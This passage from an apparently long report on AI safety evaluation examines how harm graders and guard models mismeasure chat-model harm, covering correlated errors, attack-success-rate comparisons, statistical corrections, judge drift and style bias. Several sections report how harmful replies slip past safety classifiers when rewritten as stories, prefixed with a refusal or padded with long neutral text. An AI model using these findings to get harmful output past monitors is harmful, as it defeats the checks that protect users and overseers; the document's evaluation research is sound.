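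The errors are unlikely to be independent. A conversation about a relative's suicide may contain alarming words in every turn, while one about a holiday contains none, so the false alarms will tend to fall in the same few conversations. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, describe a model for errors of this kind, in which each item has its own error rate and a single number, ρ, measures how strongly errors on the same item correlate. Treating each conversation as an item, and keeping the average false positive rate at 2 per cent per turn, gives these shares of harmless conversations with at least one flag:

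| Correlation ρ | 20 turns | 50 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 33% | 64% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 9% |
| 1 (all turns alike) | 2% | 2% |

Zhang and Martinez had seven open-weight models rate each item ten times, so their results describe repeated ratings of the same text rather than ratings of successive turns. On the part of their data with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlations lay between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Errors on successive turns probably correlate less because the texts differ, but an evaluator would have to measure that correlation before relying on any row of the table.

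Correlation between errors reduces false alarms, but it makes the grader more likely to miss every harmful reply in a conversation. Suppose a conversation contains eight harmful replies and the grader has a 20 per cent chance of catching each. If the errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one is 83 per cent. If a shared cause, such as a kind tone, means the grader either catches all eight or misses all eight, the chance is still 20 per cent. The tablets conversation is closer to this second case, so scoring more of its turns would help less than the calculation for independent errors suggests.

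### One attempt or several hundred

The same arithmetic applies when evaluators draw several replies to one request. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine attack success rates, which measure how often attempts to elicit harmful replies succeed. They treat each rate as an estimate of an estimand, the quantity in the wider population that the evaluator wants to know. Two rates are comparable only if their estimands are comparable and each rate is a valid measurement of its estimand.

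One published comparison failed the first requirement. It reported success rates of 0.89 and 0.31 for two methods tested on the same version of Llama 2, and concluded that the method with the higher rate was more effective. The lower rate came from one reply per request. For the higher rate, the researchers drew 392 replies per request and judged only the most promising one. A request with a 1 per cent chance of success on each reply has a 98 per cent chance of at least one success in 392, since 1 − 0.99³⁹² = 0.98. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing a new drug's two-year survival rate with an old drug's three-year rate.

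They also ran an experiment with 100 requests. For most sampling settings, the success rate for a single reply stayed at about 0.2, but the rate for at least one success in 49 replies varied considerably, because it depends on how risk is spread over the requests. Suppose one model has a 20 per cent chance of failing on every request, while another always fails on 20 of the 100 requests and never on the rest. Both fail on 20 per cent of single replies. With 49 replies to each request, the first model fails at least once on practically every request, while the second still fails on only 20 per cent of them.

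Whether to use the harm rate for a single reply or the rate over many replies depends on which user the evaluation is about. The single-reply rate describes what an ordinary user will encounter, while the rate over many replies describes what someone who keeps trying can obtain. Similarly, a verdict that counts a 50-turn conversation as harmful if any turn is flagged measures something different from a verdict on a single reply, so the two don't belong in the same ranking.

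### From the true rate to the flagged share

Grader errors distort a figure even when its estimand is clear. Let θ be the true share of harmful items. The grader flags a share TPR of the harmful items and a share FPR of the harmless ones, so the expected flagged share is

m = TPR · θ + FPR · (1 − θ).

For the grader in the earlier table of 1,000 replies, this gives 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.125, which matches the 12.5 per cent it flagged. The formula can be rearranged as m = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · θ. With this grader, a model that never does harm therefore still scores 5 per cent, and differences between models' true harm rates shrink to three-quarters of their size. If a developer reduced true harm from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the flagged share would fall only from 5.75 to about 5.08 per cent.

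Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that an uncorrected score is too high when the true rate is low and too low when the true rate is high. False positives and false negatives cancel when the true rate θ equals FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR), which is 20 per cent for this grader. Most models that developers consider releasing presumably do harm less often than that, so their uncorrected scores would be too high.

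An error that affected every model equally would at least leave the ranking intact. Chouldechova and colleagues show how easily the ranking can change when error rates differ between models, even if the grader is equally accurate on both. In their example, half of each model's replies are truly harmful:

| | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Expected flagged share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.46 |
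| Model B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.60 |

Model B appears 14 points more harmful, although the models are equally harmful. Reporting the grader's accuracy for each model would not reveal the problem, because accuracy counts misses and false alarms together, even though misses lower the harm score and false alarms raise it. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each model.

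Such differences can have many causes, including reply length and style, and they occur in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24 per cent for Claude Haiku and 40 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64 and 36 per cent respectively. The judges ranked the two models in opposite orders, so at least one ranking must be wrong.

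The formula also works for whole conversations if the error rates are those of the conversation verdict. Suppose two models each produce one harmful reply in 10 per cent of their conversations and differ only in conversation length, with 20 turns for the first and 10 for the second. If the grader catches 80 per cent of harmful turns and wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless ones, with errors independent from turn to turn, the first model scores 39 per cent under the any-turn rule and the second scores 25 per cent.

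### Correcting the rate

If both error rates are known, solving the formula for θ gives the true rate:

θ = (m − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

With m at 12.5 per cent, the earlier grader's corrected rate is (0.125 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 10 per cent, which matches the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It requires TPR to exceed FPR, and it can produce impossible results, such as a rate slightly below zero if the same grader flagged only 4 per cent of a model's replies. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents stay within authorised limits, keeps corrected rates between 0 and 1. It treats them as a sensitivity analysis and reports the uncorrected estimate as one of its main results.

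In practice, evaluators estimate TPR and FPR from items that people have labelled, and Lee and colleagues include the uncertainty of those estimates in the confidence interval. For large samples, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[ m(1 − m)/n + (1 − θ)² · FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ + θ² · TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ ] / (TPR − FPR)²,

where n is the number of items that only the grader has scored, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful items with human labels. If the earlier grader scores 10,000 new replies and its error rates come from the 900 harmless and 100 harmful replies in the table, the corrected rate is 10 per cent, plus or minus 2.2 points. Scoring a million replies would only narrow this to 2.0 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human labels. With 100 harmless labels instead of 900, the margin for 10,000 replies would be 5.3 points. When harm is rare,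 even a small mistake in the false positive rate matters a great deal, so much of the labelling effort should go into harmless replies.

Using human labels alone is sometimes better than using a grader. Lee and colleagues compare the corrected estimate with the share of harmful items that people find in a random sample of the same size. If the grader is equally good at recognising harmful and harmless items, their condition for when a grader is worth using implies that it must be right about 93 per cent of the time when 10 per cent of items are harmful, and about 99 per cent of the time when 1 per cent are. None of the seven judges they tested on a set of human preferences between chatbot replies was good enough.

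Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use the same relation to test whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. For the earlier grader, a limit of 10 per cent on the true harm rate becomes a limit of 12.5 per cent on the flagged rate. They then lower this limit to allow for uncertainty in both samples, which keeps the risk of certifying an unsafe model at about 5 per cent. Their test certified safe models less often than it would have with exactly known error rates. They also warn that the test's approximations may lose precision when failures are rare, as they usually are in safety testing.

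Prediction-powered inference starts instead from h, the share of harmful items in the human-labelled sample, and adjusts it:

θ = h + λ · (m − mₕ).

Here mₕ is the share of the labelled sample that the grader flags, and λ is a weight that shrinks towards zero when the grader is poor, leaving the human estimate almost unchanged. Feng and colleagues found that such methods usually outperformed their own test, though the methods reveal less about how the grader fails. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that tests corrected in this way kept false findings at the intended rate, while tests on uncorrected judge scores often found differences that didn't exist.

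The two corrections rest on different assumptions. Prediction-powered inference can give a wrong estimate if harm is more common in the labelled sample than in the test set. The inverse formula still works in that case, but only if the grader's chance of flagging an item depends only on whether the item is harmful. A grader that isn't given the conversation violates this assumption, because its chance of flagging a harmful reply also depends on whether the harm is visible in the reply.

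Neither method corrects errors that arise before grading, such as simulated users who behave unlike real ones. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) suggests that losses of validity at different stages compound, so that a test losing 30, 20 and 25 per cent at three stages would retain at most 42 per cent. Caban calls this a heuristic, and validity probably can't be expressed in percentages that can be multiplied. But it is a useful reminder that a good correction for the grader doesn't make the whole test valid.

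### Two models that fail in different ways

An example with invented numbers shows how grading replies without context can affect a comparison between two models, Blunt and Gentle. Each model gives harmful replies 10 per cent of the time. The grader wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless replies. It catches 90 per cent of overt harm, which is visible in the reply, but only 20 per cent of contextual harm, which depends on earlier turns. Overt harm accounts for 90 per cent of Blunt's harmful replies and 20 per cent of Gentle's.

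| | Blunt | Gentle |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of harm | 10% | 10% |
| Overall TPR | 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 20% = 83% | 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 20% = 34% |
| Harmful replies flagged, as a share of all replies | 8.3% | 3.4% |
| Harmless replies flagged, as a share of all replies | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Flagged share | 12.8% | 7.9% |

Gentle looks considerably safer than Blunt, although it gives harmful replies just as often. If its mix of overt and contextual harm stayed the same, Gentle would have to give harmful replies 27 per cent of the time for its flagged share to match Blunt's. The two columns could also describe one model before and after training. If training removed most overt harm but made contextual harm more common, the score would fall by more than a third with no reduction in harm.

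Applying a single correction to both models enlarges any false difference between their scores along with any real one. Using the average of their true positive rates, 58.5 per cent, the formula gives 14.6 per cent for Blunt and 5.4 per cent for Gentle, which widens the gap from 4.9 points to 9.2. Any shared correction does this because it subtracts the same FPR from both scores and then divides both by TPR − FPR, which is less than one.

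Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, observed this with real judges, though on exam questions rather than harm. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judge's uncorrected scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and applying the same correction to both models put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its acceptance rates for the two differed by only 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen.

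Correcting each model's score with its own TPR would fix the invented example, because the formula would then return 10 per cent for both. But Gentle's estimate would be much less certain. With 10,000 graded replies and 1,000 human labels per model, divided as before, the margin would be 2.1 points for Blunt and 5.8 for Gentle. In Fiedler's biology comparison, applying the inverse formula separately to each model gave an interval from −63.5 to +52.8 points, too wide to show which model was ahead. Prediction-powered inference, also applied to each model separately, got the direction right but put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, about three times the true difference.

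Another option is to correct errors separately within groups of similar items. Lee and colleagues suggest grouping by features such as reply length, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates error rates for each group because a single pair of rates mixes easy and difficult cases. However, the evaluator has to assign every item to a group before knowing whether it is harmful. Length and topic are easy to record, but someone has to read the conversation to find out that a reply's harm depends on context.

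The flagged share alone can't separate the two kinds of harm. If a is the share of replies with overt harm and b the share with contextual harm, the invented grader's expected flagged share is

m = 0.05 + 0.85a + 0.15b.

This is one equation with two unknowns. Gentle's 7.9 per cent is consistent with 3.4 per cent overt harm and no contextual harm, with 19.3 per cent contextual harm and no overt harm, and with every mixture in between. For Blunt, the possible totals run from 9.2 to 52 per cent. Since the ranges overlap, the scores don't determine which model is more harmful, even though the evaluator knows the grader's exact error rates for both kinds of harm. If the grader flagged contextual harm no more often than harmless replies, b would drop out of the equation, and the score would contain no information about contextual harm.

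Human labels can supply the missing information, but only if the annotators see more than the grader does. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that when human labels contain errors, the estimated TPR and FPR describe agreement with the annotators rather than with the truth. Suppose annotators read Gentle's replies one at a time and recognise only the overt harm. They would label 2 per cent of the replies harmful, and measured against their labels the grader would have a TPR of 90 per cent and an FPR of 6.2 per cent. The formula would then give a corrected rate of exactly 2 per cent, although the true rate is 10 per cent. One can also correct for known human error rates, provided that the annotators and the grader err independently on items with the same true status. Here they do not, because both miss the same replies for the same reason.

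*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a paper on content moderation, warns that error rates from a convenient set of examples can make the correction wrong if the labeller makes more mistakes on risky or widely viewed content. It recommends sampling the validation items the same way as the items in the main measurement. For a dialogue model, a validation set of openly harmful replies would put the grader's TPR at 90 per cent, and Gentle's corrected rate would then be 3.4 per cent.

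## Scores that follow style, format or the model's manner instead of harm

Blunt and Gentle got different scores because the grader could detect more of Blunt's harm. Two models can also get different scores because of how they write. One may open its replies with an apology, and another may answer in lists or tell stories. These habits don't change what a reader could do with the reply, so a harm score that varies with them contains what Messick called construct-irrelevant variance. If each model has its own writing habits, the grader's error rates will differ between models, and by the error formula two equally harmful models will then have different flagged shares.

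This variance often comes from the examples a grader learns from. Chat models tend to apologise when they refuse, so apologies are common in safe replies and rare in harmful ones. Suppose 80 per cent of the safe replies in a dataset contain an apology, but only 5 per cent of the harmful ones do. A program that flagged every reply without an apology would catch 95 per cent of the harmful replies and wrongly flag 20 per cent of the safe ones. With equal numbers of each, it would be right 87.5 per cent of the time without measuring harm. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, point out that such a dataset can't be used to tell whether a grader agrees with people because it recognises safety or apologies. To find out, an evaluator has to change the manner of a reply and keep its content the same.

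### Changing the style and keeping the content

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, ran this test on 100 replies, half of them harmful, from a public dataset with human labels. They had a language model rewrite each reply as bullet points, as formal news and as a story. Human labels for the rewritten replies, which the team collected without showing the original labels, matched the originals in at least 99 per cent of cases. Four open graders then scored every version. The stories made the most difference:

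| Grader | Harmful replies missed, of 50 (original → story) | Harmless replies flagged, of 50 | All replies flagged, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 → 18 | 11 → 7 | 55 → 39 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 → 35 | 5 → 2 | 30 → 17 |
| WildGuard | 1 → 6 | 6 → 3 | 55 → 47 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 → 1 | 6 → 9 | 54 → 58 |

The HarmBench classifier's false negative rate, the share of harmful replies it missed, rose from 0.12 to 0.36 when the replies were written as stories. A model that started telling stories would appear much safer under this grader and slightly less safe under Llama Guard 3, even though its content was equally harmful. The increase amounts to twelve replies. That is probably too many for chance, since the grader scored the same replies in both styles, but the small changes for Llama Guard 3 could easily be noise. The HarmBench increase is also the worst result from four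 graders and three styles. Bullet points slightly improved the accuracy of all four graders.

Length also affected scores. When Eiras and colleagues added harmless text after each reply, the HarmBench classifier missed more of the harmful replies as the added text got longer, up to 94 per cent. They were testing deliberate evasion, but a long-winded model might produce a milder version of the effect by accident.

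Rewriting a reply can subtly change its content, even if the human label stays the same. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) avoided this by leaving each reply untouched and adding a fixed passage before or after it. They used 300 harmful replies, 300 refusals, nine passages and eight graders. For most graders, they also measured how often the verdict changed when the same text was scored again.

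Adding a short refusal before an otherwise unchanged harmful reply changed 19.9 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe". When GPT-4o-mini scored the original replies repeatedly, its verdicts varied only 0.5 per cent of the time. The same refusal changed 0.4 per cent of Claude Haiku 4.5's correct verdicts. A preface that presented the reply as university course material changed 12.3 per cent of Llama Guard 4's correct verdicts, but only 1.0 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's. Verdicts from OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b never changed by more than their random variation. Sensitivity to style is therefore a fault of particular graders, and a developer can avoid it.

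Repeating the measurement hardly helps. When Zhou and colleagues took the majority of three verdicts, the share of verdicts that GPT-4o-mini changed fell only from 19.9 to 18.2 per cent. With a different rubric, which briefly told the model to ignore tone and framing and grade only actionable harmful content, the share was 1.7 per cent. The original rubric had also told it to judge content and not tone, but at greater length.

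A refusal is arguably more than style, because it changes what the message as a whole asserts. Zhou and colleagues therefore reported separately on passages that add only tone, such as a disclaimer or a moral reflection. These changed 2.1 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts, 1.7 per cent of Llama Guard 4's and at most 0.6 per cent of any other language-model grader's. Tone alone had little effect, and most of the large figures come from passages that make a claim.

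The uneven effect of the added refusal matters more for comparisons between models. The refusal changed GPT-4o-mini's verdict on 39 per cent of the harmful replies by Vicuna-13B and 26 per cent of those by Llama-2-7B, but on 8 per cent of those by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Even if all four models apologised equally often, the grader would miss more of the harm from some than from others.

A judge's bias may decide nearly every close call but have a modest effect on a ranking. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant asked eleven language-model judges which of two replies was safer, or whether they were equally safe. In one test, the replies were identical except that one began with an apology, and GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic one by a net 97 percentage points. In a more realistic test, the replies came from two different models, and they added an apology to every reply from one of them. That model's win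 rate rose by at most 15 points, because the replies also differed in content, but 15 points would still reverse many close comparisons. Swapping the order of the replies changed one judge's result by 29 points. The judges that agreed best with human annotators were not necessarily the most robust, so an evaluator needs to check both agreement and robustness.

### An audit of replies that a grader had already flagged

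Experiments with added passages can't show how often such errors occur in unaltered replies, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) offers some evidence. The researchers put 100 harmful requests to four open-weight models in five ways and scored the replies with a grader called StrongREJECT. They then collected human labels for 6,642 replies that StrongREJECT had flagged. The labels ran from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and replies labelled 3 or higher counted as harmful.

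By this standard, 1,437 of the flagged replies (22 per cent) were harmful and 5,205 (78 per cent) were false alarms. The paper's text swaps these percentages. The most common human rating was 1.

StrongREJECT may still grade most replies correctly. One of the five methods draws up to 10,000 replies to a single request, and the great majority of all the replies were refusals or otherwise harmless. If 0.35 per cent of replies were harmful, a grader that caught 80 per cent of those and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of the rest would produce about the same mixture of correct flags and false alarms as StrongREJECT does. These false alarms become a problem when an evaluation counts a request as a success once any reply to it reaches the threshold, as evaluations often do, because the first flag may be wrong.

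The team then tested four other graders on 2,746 of the labelled replies, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies for each combination of model and method. Many of the accuracies were close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and they varied with the model, the method and the content of the request. For requests in plain form, the HarmBench classifier correctly graded 45 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's replies and 58 per cent of Gemma 27B's. A better threshold would not have helped much. One grader, JailJudge, had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64 on Llama's replies, depending on the method (0.5 is chance).

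The comparison with a coin flip is misleading about overall accuracy, because every harmless reply in the audit was one that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged. Suppose another grader wrongly flags 40 out of 1,000 harmless replies, and StrongREJECT wrongly flags 50. If 30 replies are on both lists, the other grader has a false positive rate of 4 per cent overall but 60 per cent in an audit of StrongREJECT's flags. The audit also leaves out every harmful reply that StrongREJECT passed, so it can't be used to estimate how much harm graders miss. It is good evidence that false alarms are common among flags in this kind of testing, and that several graders tend to raise them on the same replies.

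Some of the disagreement may be over what counts as harm. The annotators rated whether the model complied, so malicious code could count as harmful even if it would never run. A grader that tried to judge actual danger would have been marked wrong for labelling such code harmless.

For several kinds of request, the graders in the audit agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Their agreement can't replace human labels, as Jacobs and Wallach's example of arrest-based scores would suggest. Disagreement is also hard to interpret. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that individual judges were reasonably consistent with themselves but often disagreed with one another, and concludes that they don't share a definition of safety. If so, a panel of judges averages several constructs together.

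### A grader that changed without notice

The date of grading can also affect a score. Perspective is the best-documented case, because researchers had stored both the texts and their scores. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers use to test whether models continue them with toxic text. The scores published in 2020 classed 21,744 of the openings as toxic, but when Perspective rescored the full dataset in February 2023, the count was only 11,676.

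Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored stored replies from the 37 models in HELM, a benchmark run by Stanford researchers that had kept the score each model received when it joined. Rescoring changed the share of replies scored as toxic for 13 models and the rank of 24, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd. Although HELM was only about six months old, a model's rank had depended partly on when it was scored.

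Each version of Perspective scored the same text consistently, so an evaluator who scored a text twice on one day would not have noticed that scores changed between versions. Perspective's developers announced some updates but said they could not announce all. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend keeping a fixed set of control texts, rescoring them whenever a new model is added to a benchmark, and regrading every model if the control scores have changed.

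*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models. It also reports that the service scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from the published documentation. Harmful content later in a long reply therefore had no effect on its score.

Perspective also has a history of dialect bias. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which it disproportionately flagged African-American English and reclaimed slurs. Its scores also varied by language. An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Jigsaw did not document who the annotators were, so outsiders could measure these differences but could not tell whether they came from the annotators, their instructions or the texts they had labelled. Some developers used Perspective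 to filter training data and then to grade the models they trained on it. The filter removed more text in the dialects that Perspective over-flagged, and a good toxicity score afterwards would not show that loss. These findings concern Perspective and classifiers of its generation, and today's language-model judges need to be tested separately for the same bias.

After Jigsaw closes its Perspective service on 31 December 2026, nobody will be able to check an old score or grade a new model on the same scale. Hartmann and colleagues have archived scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, but the archive can't be used to grade new texts. Other hosted graders carry a similar risk. OpenAI's moderation service, for instance, uses a model name that always refers to the latest version, so the model can change while an evaluator's code stays the same.

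### Separating the construct from the method

Psychologists have a general test for whether scores reflect a construct or the method used to measure it. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and putting all the correlations in one table. Suppose parents and teachers each rate the same children for shyness and for untidiness. If the ratings measure shyness, the parents' shyness ratings should agree well with the teachers' shyness ratings (convergent validity) and less well with anyone's untidiness ratings (discriminant validity). If the parents' shyness ratings agree best with the parents' untidiness ratings, they probably reflect each parent's general opinion of the child.

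Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted this test to 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and ran 53 models on them. They grouped the benchmarks by stated concept, such as refusal, bias or reasoning, and compared how each one ranked the models. The analysis covered 48 benchmarks, because they excluded four that barely separated the models and four whose rankings were unreliable because models answered in the wrong format.

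Benchmarks of the same capability usually ranked the models similarly, but safety benchmarks often did not. In refusal, bias and unsafe-text detection, many pairs of benchmarks meant to measure the same concept had correlations near or below zero. A developer could therefore look good on one refusal benchmark and bad on another with the same model.

Some benchmarks agreed more with tests of a different concept than with tests of their own. BBQ is a set of questions about texts that involve social stereotypes, and many of the questions can't be answered from the text. Its accuracy score ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks did than like other tests of bias did. A model can get a BBQ question wrong because it relies on the stereotype or because it reasons poorly about the text. This score is the only measure of bias that the developers of several recent models have published.

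Desai and colleagues then tested whether a shared scoring format explains agreement between benchmarks better than a shared concept. For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they predicted each pair's correlation from whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a format (multiple choice, exact match or a language-model judge). The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they grouped formats only by whether a language model was the judge, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the coefficient for concept fell to −0.058.

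These coefficients are weaker evidence than they look because format and concept nearly coincide in this test. Language-model judges scored all but one of the refusal benchmarks and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks. Reasoning and comprehension benchmarks may agree with each other because both depend on a model's general ability, and that agreement would then appear as an effect of format. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust for general ability. The most informative case is the one refusal benchmark in multiple-choice form, though it is only a single benchmark. It ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like other refusal tests.

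Their comparison of bias benchmarks gives clearer evidence. If a benchmark measures gender bias, its gender scores should agree with those from other benchmarks. But the average correlation was 0.72 higher between gender and race scores from the same benchmark than between gender scores from different benchmarks. This held for both older and newer models.

Desai and colleagues reply that safety concepts may have many dimensions, and that what counts as safe can depend on the task, the user and the setting. They therefore don't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. They compare safety concepts with the Apgar score for newborn babies, which can be useful even though the five signs it adds up, including colour and pulse, need not correlate with each other.

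This is a reasonable explanation for the low correlations, since two refusal benchmarks may cover different dangers and a model can handle one well and another badly. But then a good result on one benchmark is poor evidence about the other, so a developer can't report either as the model's "safety". Multiple dimensions of safety also wouldn't explain why race and gender scores from the same benchmark agree so closely.

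### A matrix for turn-level and conversation-level graders

Desai and colleagues left out benchmarks with more than one turn to save computing time, so their results don't show how the input window affects scores. The same kind of matrix could compare three methods: a grader that receives one exchange at a time, the same grader reading the whole conversation, and experts reading the full transcripts. The evaluator would combine the turn scores by a fixed rule, such as the mean. Each method would rate harm and also a trait that could be mistaken for the absence of harm, such as the warmth of the assistant's replies.

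The conversations need to include warm and cold replies in equal proportions among harmful and harmless cases. Otherwise warmth would predict harm, and a grader could score well by measuring the wrong trait. With invented correlations, the matrix might look like this:

| | Experts: harm | Experts: warmth | Turns: harm | Turns: warmth | Conversation: harm | Conversation: warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
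| Experts: harm | (0.85) | | | | | |
| Experts: warmth | 0.00 | (0.85) | | | | |
| Turns: harm | 0.27 | −0.54 | (0.95) | | | |
| Turns: warmth | 0.00 | 0.72 | −0.64 | (0.95) | | |
| Conversation: harm | 0.63 | −0.09 | 0.27 | −0.08 | (0.95) | |
| Conversation: warmth | 0.00 | 0.72 | −0.48 | 0.64 | −0.08 | (0.95) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, the correlation of each score with a repeat of the same measurement. Both graders are highly reliable, but the other correlations count against the turn-level grader. Its harm score correlates at only 0.27 with the experts' harm ratings and at −0.54 with their warmth ratings, so it mostly reflects warmth, with warmer conversations scored as less harmful. The conversation-level grader's harm score follows the experts' harm ratings and is almost unrelated to warmth.

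The conversation-level grader would be less credible if its harm scores followed warmth or transcript length while the turn-level scores agreed with the experts about harm. This could happen because a longer window exposes a grader to more of the model's manner as well as more evidence about harm.

Without the experts, the evaluator would know only that the two harm scores correlate at 0.27 and couldn't tell which grader is at fault. A high correlation would be just as ambiguous, because both scores could be following warmth, in which case they would agree closely with each other but poorly with the experts.

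The test also assumes that warmth is not part of the harm, but in the tablets conversation it may be. An evaluator who counts warmth as part of the harm should expect some correlation between the two in the experts' own ratings and use another trait for the comparison, such as the formality of the replies.

The correlation of 0.87 that Weilnhammer and colleagues found between turn averages and conversation scores would fill one cell of such a matrix. Their judges rated several kinds of risk at both levels, so the team could fill in some other cells from existing scores and check whether a turn-level score for one risk correlates more strongly with the conversation-level score for the same risk than with those for other risks.

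## Whether showing the grader the whole conversation solves the problem

The obvious fix is to give the grader the whole transcript. This can only help a perfect grader, because it can ignore the extra text and return its old verdict. In the paracetamol example, a grader that received only the reply made at least 20 errors in 1,000, and one that also received the user's question could avoid them all. The full transcript would also let the grader distinguish the user who has stopped treatment from the student who has finished exams.

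Actual graders have no such guarantee. They may be distracted by turns that don't matter, or fail to connect the ones that do.

### Guard models on conversations and on single statements

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for showing the grader the whole conversation. The team used language models to write safe and unsafe test items based on more than 150 published safety policies. Some items are single statements or instructions, and others are conversations in which the user's intention emerges gradually. The team compared these formats in two of its eight domains, code generation and cybersecurity, after excluding five of 19 guard models for very poor performance. F1 scores were higher on conversations for 12 of the remaining 14 models in code generation and 13 in cybersecurity, with an average gain of over 5 per cent. Kang and colleagues attribute the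 gain to the richer context.

There are other possible explanations, because the conversations and the single statements are different texts. A generated conversation may simply contain more openly harmful material. F1 can also rise when a guard flags more of everything. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless items,

F1 = 2 · TPR / (1 + TPR + FPR).

Suppose a guard catches 40 per cent of harmful statements and wrongly flags 15 per cent of harmless ones, which gives an F1 of 52 per cent. If it flags ten percentage points more of each kind when they are presented as conversations, F1 rises to 57 per cent, although the guard is no better at telling harmful from harmless. This is a realistic worry because most guards in the benchmark flagged too little. The benchmark result does show that a conversational format doesn't by itself make guard models fail. To show that the guards use the earlier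 turns, the team would have to run them on the same conversations again with those turns removed.

Pavlopoulos and colleagues had made roughly that comparison in 2020, with much weaker classifiers. They trained several on Wikipedia comments, with and without the parent comment as input, and tested them all against labels from workers who had read the parent. Versions of BERT, an early language model, reached an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.76 without the parent and 0.73 to 0.75 with it. Two classifiers trained on much larger sets of comments scored slightly higher when the team joined the parent's text to the comment. Perspective rose from 0.79 to 0.82 and another version of BERT from 0.78 to 0.82, but neither gain was statistically significant.

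The team's explanation was that comments whose toxicity depends on context are too rare for a classifier to learn from. The data support this. Only 151 of the 10,000 comments labelled in context were toxic, and 60 per cent of the data went into training, so a classifier had about 90 toxic examples. If half of those looked harmless alone, as in the smaller sample, only about 45 could teach it how context matters. The test sets contained only about 30 toxic comments each, too few to rule out a useful gain from context. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against showing classifiers the conversation, but the scarcity of context-dependent examples is still a problem for developers who fine-tune guards on ordinary data.

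### Harmful passages in long texts

A longer window also has a drawback. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) took short prompts and replies labelled safe or unsafe in existing datasets and surrounded each with neutral Wikipedia text until the whole reached a set length between about 250 and 32,000 words. It tested 13 guard models, two of them in both strict and lenient modes, for a total of 15 configurations. The table gives the true positive rate for four configurations and the average for all 15.

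| Guard | 250 words | 1,000 words | 4,000 words | 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 84% | 82% | 81% | 69% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict) | 88% | 85% | 80% | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66% | 38% | 26% | 15% |
| WildGuard | 86% | 76% | 14% | 0% |
| Average of all 15 | 73% | 61% | 44% | 23% |

The loss averaged 50 points and ranged from 15 for gpt-oss-safeguard to 86 for WildGuard. At 1,000 words, which a ten-turn conversation with hundred-word replies can easily reach, the average loss was already 12 points.

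The share of harmless items that the guards passed changed by only about one point on average, because increases and decreases largely cancelled out. Eleven configurations passed more harmless items at the greatest length than at the smallest, as one would expect of guards that flag less of everything. The other four passed fewer, partly because they stopped producing usable answers. At 32,000 words, 40 per cent of WildGuard's outputs contained no recognisable verdict. The team counted these as errors, so only part of WildGuard's 86-point loss came from judging harmful items safe.

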